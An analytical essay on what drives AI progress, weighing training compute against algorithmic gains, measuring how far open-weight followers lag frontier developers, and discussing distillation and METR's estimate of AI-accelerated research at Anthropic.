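The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which suits a score that can't rise above 100%. Increasing compute tenfold always adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69% but a score of 90% only to 95%.

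Compute here means training compute, which Mertens and colleagues estimate from parameters and training tokens with the usual rule of thumb. The period term represents methods that spread through the whole field. It measures how much better models from a given period perform than models from the first year of the data, after adjusting for compute and developer. The developer term measures a fixed advantage for each of ten well-known developers over small ones. This advantage, which they call the "secret sauce", might come from private data, engineering skill or a stronger model to learn from. The model term is the part of a model's performance that the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

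Since tenfold compute is worth 0.789, a simple formula converts any other effect into the increase in compute that would do the same job:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

Models from July 2024 to March 2025 have a period effect of 0.692. Dividing this by 0.789, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, gives 0.877. A developer in the first year would therefore have needed 10^0.877, or 7.5, times as much compute to reach the same score. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 makes it 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer. The ranges in the table are based on the study's standard errors, with 0.789 taken as exact.

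| Term | Effect | Equivalent increase in compute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest period | 0.692 | 7.5 times | 3.6 to 16 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 times | 0.6 to 8 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 8.7 times | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10.5 times | 0.2 to 550 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 61 times | 37 to 99 |

The study therefore can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic train more efficiently than small developers, probably because the data include so few of their models. The 0.789 is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.41 to 1.17, which would put the 7.5 anywhere between about 4 and 47.

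Over the same period, the compute used for the best-scoring model grew by a factor of about 5,000, according to the study's figures. That is about 3.7 tenfold increases, while a factor of 7.5 is less than one tenfold increase.

### One dataset, three comparisons

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This doesn't show that compute explains the same share of the differences between models in general, or that small models improved mainly because of compute.

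| Comparison | What happened | Part played by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of the first period and best of the last | Score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% | More than the whole rise |
| All 809 models | Scores varied widely | 32% of the variation |
| Smallest models from major developers to reach 15% | Compute fell 50-fold and the score rose slightly | None, since better methods had to make up for the loss |

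The best model was Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start of the period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end, which scored 2.5 higher in log-odds. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

The figure of 80 to 90% comes from a different calculation, in which Mertens and colleagues add up the terms for a single model and work out compute's share of the total. That share is 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5, but it depends on the unit used to measure compute, because changing the unit shifts the logarithm by a constant. The logarithm of GPT-4.5's compute is 27.6 in FLOP but only 9.6 in units of a billion billion FLOP, so the larger unit would give compute a smaller share of the same score. The change between two models is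 the same in either unit, which makes it better evidence that compute drove the frontier.

Compute explains much less of the variation across all 809 models because many of them hardly differ in compute. Most are on a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 entries are built on only 211 base models. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model have almost the same compute, so something else must explain any difference in their scores. Period and developer together account for about 21% of the variation, and 47% remains unexplained. Even among models from the same developer, compute efficiency is 41 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th.

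Among small models, the study compares Google's Flan UL2, which scored 16.6%, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to the saving. If the comparison includes small developers, the saving reaches 8,000-fold. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, and the study counts only the compute for that training. A newcomer without a larger model to start from would need far more compute.

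### Testing the frontier result

OpenAI and its closed rivals don't publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, looks much too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the training used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model in Epoch AI's records with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released the same month as GPT-4.5.

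With the lower figures, compute at the frontier grew by a factor of roughly 150 to 700, rather than 5,000. If the slope of 0.789 stays the same, this growth would account for 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds. That is still most of the improvement, whereas growth by a factor of 5,000 would imply a rise of more than 2.5.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. The best model is then DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, and they conclude that compute still matters most. But this check seems to contain a bigger error than the one it was meant to catch. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The study gives its compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the rule of thumb if one counts all 671 billion. Counting only the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth as much.

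The training time supports the smaller number. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Even at top speed, the chips could have done only about a third of the operations that the larger number requires in that time.

DeepSeek-V3 would then have used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the study's own slope, that should have raised the score from 30% to about 41%, and better methods or data would have to explain the rest of the rise to 73%. This correction is rough, because recounting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. The miscount probably also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may help explain its low multiplier of 2.3. The printed breakdown for DeepSeek-V3 is also inconsistent, since its parts add up to 1.2, while the two scores imply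 a rise of 1.8 and the table gives 2.5.

The estimated 7.5-fold gain from shared progress is also fragile. The same formula gives a 2.2-fold gain for the major developers alone, 1.7 for the smaller half of their models and 51 for the larger half. In the full sample, the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, with none afterwards. Methods are unlikely to have stopped improving in mid-2024, so the period term may also reflect changes in the kinds of models people were uploading.

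Other checks support the study. Its results change very little with quarterly periods or a smooth trend. On a mathematics test, the estimate of shared progress is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and compute's share at the frontier is about three quarters. Compute was probably the largest reason the best models improved between 2022 and early 2025, but the data don't support an estimate as precise as 80 to 90%.

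### Progress after GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer, because there was no good data on how much compute they use while answering. With them included, training compute accounts for less of the progress at the frontier but is still the largest factor.

Reasoning models became much more important soon after the period the data cover. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people despite its size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then put more effort into the training that follows the initial run on large amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than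 GPT-4.5's, which had not happened before with a new numbered GPT model.

GPT-5 shows that a better model doesn't always need a larger final training run, but it is weaker evidence that compute had stopped mattering. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments, and that it chose a smaller final run because it was in a hurry and had not yet learned to use the new kind of training at full scale.

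### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found, from more than 200 results between 2012 and 2023, that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a margin of error from five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so on these figures compute has contributed more than algorithms, but not overwhelmingly more.

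Several other estimates are close to threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one based on the price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But *The Closing Window* (2026) gives published estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, explains why the estimates differ so much. Developers often keep their compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few comparable models to work with. Ho also assumed in one study that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this can bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues partly deal with this problem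 by including developer terms in their study, but they assume that a company's advantage never changes.

Ho still thinks progress has been fast. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard knowledge test, which suggests a gain of two to five times a year. Ho's best guess for all kinds of training is ten times a year, with a range of two to 50 times.

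If methods became ten times more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain from the differences in the two models' design. Better data could account for part of the gain. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) by training small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

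Those two figures multiply to 44, but combining the newest recipe with the newest data gave only about a 15-fold gain. The experiment also stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Careful data selection helps a small model, which can use only a limited amount of data, but a large model needs trillions of tokens, so most of the data can't be discarded. Many changes to model design are meant to keep a long training run from breaking down or to let it spread over more chips, not to save compute. They bring no measurable gain in a small test but can make a large run possible.

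| Estimate | Period | What improved | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | 2.8 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro scores, shared progress only | About 3.5 times |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2019–2025 | Ten fairly easy tests, small models only | 1.6 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Early 2026 | Capability in general, from all training | 10 times |

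The figure for Mertens and colleagues is based on a 7.5-fold gain over 19 or 20 months, the time from the middle of their first period to the middle of their last.

### Methods that work better at scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that the saving from the most important improvements depends on the model's size. To find the changes behind the 22,000-fold gain, they trained small models, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, they made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly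 overlap.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM and processes all the words in a passage together instead of one after another. The part of a model's error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.093 for a modern Transformer and compute^−0.067 for an LSTM. Halving that error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of 18 with each halving.

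Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the size of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to the Transformer increased compute efficiency 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training data, multiplied it by another 3.7, and all other improvements together multiplied it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year. Someone still training models with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from the same research. Cheaper hardware brings a larger gain than that in ten years if Moore's law holds.

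When the benefit of a new method depends on scale, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. Suppose a developer in the LSTM era has 10¹⁶ FLOP and later gets 10²². According to the fitted curves, switching to a Transformer before the increase is equivalent to multiplying compute by about seven, while switching afterward is equivalent to multiplying it by more than 300. The developer ends up with the same model either way. But an analyst who counts the switch first will credit most of the improvement to compute, while one who counts the added compute first will give the Transformer far more credit.

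Mertens and colleagues looked for this effect by letting the slope for compute change over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, which is consistent with newer methods benefiting more from scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A published method may therefore help rich developers much more than poor ones. Anyone could read the Transformer paper in 2017, but a company that could make its models a thousand times larger gained far more from it than a university that could not. This limits how far open publication can offset unequal access to hardware.

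The size of the gain is very uncertain. The largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects to extrapolating such results by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still fit the measured results. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain across that range. The experiments did not cover better data or reasoning.

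Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much scale matters. They treat mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, of sevenfold and 20-fold, in which the gain keeps growing with compute. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, developers might look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

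Sanderson and colleagues had earlier tried to sort methods into those that need a lot of compute and those that help at any scale. They tested several on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows each method's efficiency relative to an unmodified model, where 1 means no difference.

| Method | Expected to need scale? | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
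|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier ones) | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the model share memory) | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals in a steady range) | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of words) | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Three methods not expected to need scale, combined | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

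The methods the researchers expected to need scale harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one, as predicted. But the methods they expected to help equally at any scale lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and the researchers stopped training long before the models had finished improving. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a laboratory with few chips can rely on a separate set of methods that work equally well at every scale. Some of those methods may be more useful to small models.

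### What it takes to find a better method

A method that works best in large models can take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Google's researchers developed the Transformer with about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Training the larger Apertus model took roughly 170,000 times as much compute. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some needed many chips for a short test.

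Barnett also estimates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s, or more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is fairly good news for universities, many of which could obtain eight H100s.

But a count of innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. If a few large advances account for most of the progress, losing half of the list could remove very little of that progress or nearly all of it. The count also covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and later checks that an idea still holds in a large model. Closed models are missing too, and their developers may use methods that took far more compute to find. However, researchers under a real compute limit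 would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute.

The compute needed for an innovation is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost no training, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware became cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, more than twice as many as one of the new American regional hubs could buy.

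The large AI companies already spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Its ranges for GPT-4.5's chips, training time and prices suggest that the final training run cost around $400 million, or 8% of that sum. Much of the rest went on experiments. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although its final training run was smaller that year.

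This spending makes it hard to treat compute and algorithms as rival explanations. Mertens and colleagues count only the compute used to train each model. If a company uses a billion dollars' worth of chips to discover a better way of preparing data, their equation omits that compute, and the improvement shows up as the company's "secret sauce" or in the unexplained remainder. Some of what looks like an advantage in skill may therefore come from compute the company used earlier.

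How much talented researchers can make up for a lack of compute depends on how large their experiments have to be. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on leading AI companies and gets opposite answers from two models. In the basic model, researchers and compute are good substitutes, so a company short of one can use more of the other. The second model assumes that experiments must grow with frontier AI models. In that model the two are hardly substitutes, and extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right.

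Companies with the largest data centres can test ideas at nearly full size. Lee (2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*) calculates that by the end of 2025 one site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month, less than three years after GPT-4 was a flagship model. An academic with a promising idea usually has to test it on a small model and hope that the result carries over. Gundlach and colleagues warn that this could hide some of the best ideas, because a method that helps only at scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. Public computing programmes could help, even if they never train a frontier model, by paying for a few tests at intermediate sizes to see whether a method's advantage grows.

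## How long a leading developer stays ahead

So far, leading AI developers' measured leads have been a matter of months. If compute did the most to improve the best models, a company with ten times as much of it as its rivals should stay further ahead than that. Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, because outsiders can test both. This is a reasonable way to compare leaders with followers, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic.

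### From three months to four

In October 2025, Epoch AI used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to measure how long open-weight models had taken to match the levels closed models had reached. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but the gap closed for several weeks in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

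In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag differently. For each day since 1 January, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier models and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient towards open-weight models, because it counts one as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months.

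Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. When it came out on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). It was five months behind on its first day, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better open-weight model appeared. The average lag therefore depends on how often followers release models as well as on how good the models are.

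The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the methods differ and four months is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error. Both figures measure how old the closed models are that open-weight models can match now, so they don't show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

### Other tests, other lags

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found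 that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights later that month. The model came third on a leading index of overall ability, behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Interconnects judged that the gap with the leading models had shrunk to between three and five months, from a disputed estimate of six to nine months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put such models six to seven months behind in hacking. The best of them was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is newer than Kimi K3.

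| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since 2023 | General | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available in 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General | 3 to 5 months |
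| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The sources disagree on whether open-weight models lag more in hacking or in general ability, and on whether the gap is growing. AISI's results show followers catching up from the lags of six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. But AISI warned that these results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Earlier in the year, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

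The gap is probably larger than the general figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Epoch AI also can't score models that leading companies have not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that is four months behind the public version is seven months behind the company.

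Being behind matters less to a customer who wants a cheap model. AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost an average of $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices.

### What a tenfold shortfall should cost

A simple calculation shows how surprising a four-month lag is. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both companies' effective compute grows 13.5 times a year. If nothing else separates them, the follower reaches the leader's present level when growth has made up a factor of ten, which takes

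12 × ln(10) / ln(13.5) ≈ 10.6 months.

A follower only four months behind has an effective shortfall of a factor of 13.5^(4/12), or about 2.4. It must have made up the rest of the tenfold gap, a factor of about 4.2, in some other way.

This assumes that performance depends only on effective compute, that the shortfall stays at tenfold and that growth is steady. The growth rate is close to what published estimates imply. Training compute grows fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues found a 2.8-fold yearly gain from better methods, so effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. But other estimates of progress in methods range from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year or more, and the answer changes with them.

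| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from a tenfold shortfall alone | Factor made up if the lag is 4 months | Factor made up if the lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (methods improve 1.6-fold) | 13.3 months | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 13.5 times | 10.6 months | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 50 times (methods improve tenfold) | 7.1 months | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The tenfold shortfall is also a rough figure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so the gap with each company alone was larger. Epoch AI also estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, much more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well with about an eleventh of the compute. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, six months of shared progress explains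 a factor of only about 1.7, leaving a factor of about 6.8 unexplained. Tuning to public benchmarks may account for some of the rest.

### Inventing, copying and distilling

Followers can make up for having less compute by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether each of these helps followers more than leaders, because a method that both can use equally well leaves a tenfold gap between them unchanged.

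A shortage of chips gives followers a strong reason to invent methods that save compute, and their smaller training runs let them take risks that would be too expensive in a much larger one. DeepSeek, for example, developed more efficient forms of attention and reinforcement learning. But leaders can run more experiments, and they gain more from methods that work best at scale. They can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore thinks that if either group has an advantage in inventing new methods, it is the leaders.

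Kimi K3 fits that view better than it might seem to. According to Interconnects, Moonshot reported that changes to the design, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That gain is close to the 2.8-fold yearly progress that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field, and a follower that improves at the same rate as everyone else does not catch up.

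Copying an advance is cheaper than inventing it, because researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and because companies risk less money on something already shown to be possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A very rough guess for o1 is ten times as much.

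Even so, a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy too, especially from followers that publish their work. Interconnects describes how a family of attention designs that owed much to academic research spread within two years to models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia. OpenAI and Google can use the same papers. Followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do their own research.

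A follower with fewer customers to serve can also put more of its compute into training. Not every improvement requires a new model from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training.

Distillation is the only route that clearly favours followers, because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. It may not require much data. Epoch AI reports that developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about four billion tokens, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude.

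How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the savings in initial training compute were several-fold on a graduate-level science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. These figures exaggerate the general benefit, since a distilled model may do well on a few subjects and badly on others. Olmo 3, a fully open model, offers a broader comparison. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was made.

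Distillation doesn't transfer all of a large model's ability to a small one. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while the distilled Qwen models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with seven billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distillation is unlikely to replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. A leading developer can also refuse to sell its best model.

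Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it. This roughly matches the factor of four in the calculation above. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are too rough to confirm each other.

### How much does distillation explain?

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones.

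It is unclear how much the alleged distillation helped Chinese developers. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that, according to one unnamed US official, Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

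Interconnects disagrees with the US official and argues that Kimi K3 is too good for illicit distillation to have contributed more than a little. But you can't tell from a high score where the training data came from. Interconnects has a better argument when it points to Moonshot's published design changes, which distillation can't explain. Those changes could explain much of the model's efficiency, though they may not explain why it is so close to the frontier. Interconnects had signed the July 2026 open letter defending lawful distillation.

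The timing of releases could help determine whether distillation is the main reason followers keep up. If it is, they should fall further behind whenever a leader keeps a model private, and catch up soon after it goes on sale. If they match a private model before anyone outside can query it, they must be using other methods. Either result would need careful interpretation, because leaders tend to hold back their most unusual models, which would be hard to match anyway.

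Followers can hurt a leader without overtaking it. Interconnects argues that strong free models limit what closed developers can charge, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model and makes investors less generous. It does not expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

### When extra compute buys less

A lead in compute might also lose some of its value even if followers never narrow it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers who both start with $1,000 of training compute. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The part of a model's error that training can remove is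 proportional to compute^−0.155.

The table applies these rates. The errors are percentages of the removable error that both developers started with.

| Year | Spending by the growing developer | Its remaining error | Error of the $1,000 developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 29% | 53% | 24 points |
| 5 | $580,000 | 13% | 35% | 22 points |
| 10 | $340 million | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
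| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.03% | 1.4% | 1.4 points |

The gap peaks after about three years and then shrinks, even though the difference in spending keeps growing, because the leader runs out of error to remove. An older estimate of how error falls with compute would put the peak at about ten years. Nobody can spend the $110 trillion in the last row on a model. This limit strengthens the argument, because once the leader's spending stops growing, the follower's disadvantage in compute stops growing too.

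This is compatible with compute being the main reason the best models improved, because the developer with more compute is ahead in every row. *Meek Models* is about how much that lead matters. The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been quickly catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. For developers with small training budgets, their data were inconclusive, and the gap may have been constant or growing.

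The theory also assumes that every model learns to predict the same body of human text. This was roughly true until about 2024. Developers now also train models through trial and error on new problems, which lets a company with more compute generate training data that its rivals don't have. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for this kind of training.

### Test scores and long tasks

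Whether the gap closes also depends on how people measure ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three *Meek Models* authors, narrows that paper's claim. It proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap usually persists. The exceptions are measures that rise extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

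A follower can seem to catch up with the leading developer on one measure while falling further behind on another. Suppose the follower's model gets 2% of steps wrong, the leader's gets 1% wrong, and a task fails if any step does. The models then complete 90% and 95% of five-step tasks, and have an even chance of finishing tasks of about 34 and 69 steps. Some years later, the error rates are 0.2% and 0.05%. The models now complete 99% and 99.8% of five-step tasks, so the gap on short tasks has almost closed. But they have an even chance of finishing tasks of about 346 and 1,386 steps, so the leader's model can handle tasks four times as long as the follower's, up from twice as long.

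Cheap models should become good enough for people who need a model for a fixed job. A budget smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program offers little to someone who only wants to beat people. The same applies to some dangerous abilities, for which an attacker doesn't need the best closed model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

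In long research projects, there is less of a ceiling on how much a better model can help. A model that can work reliably for twice as long may solve a problem that a slightly weaker one can't, and the first company to prove a theorem gets the credit even if its lead is small. Start-ups that use AI for routine work may therefore lose little by using last year's model, while scientists working on the hardest problems could lose a lot.

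If ability has a ceiling for the purpose in question, limits on a rival's chips only delay the rival, though the delay could last many years. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even on measures with a ceiling, the leader may pull further ahead before the gap begins to close. Followers also catch up more slowly if leaders keep their best methods secret.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Leading developers can also stay ahead by using their best models for their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years. By November, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data estimated that the gains were already large.

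METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducting about fifteen interviews and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

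METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

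With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may suggest that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that estimate substantially uncertain. If it is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

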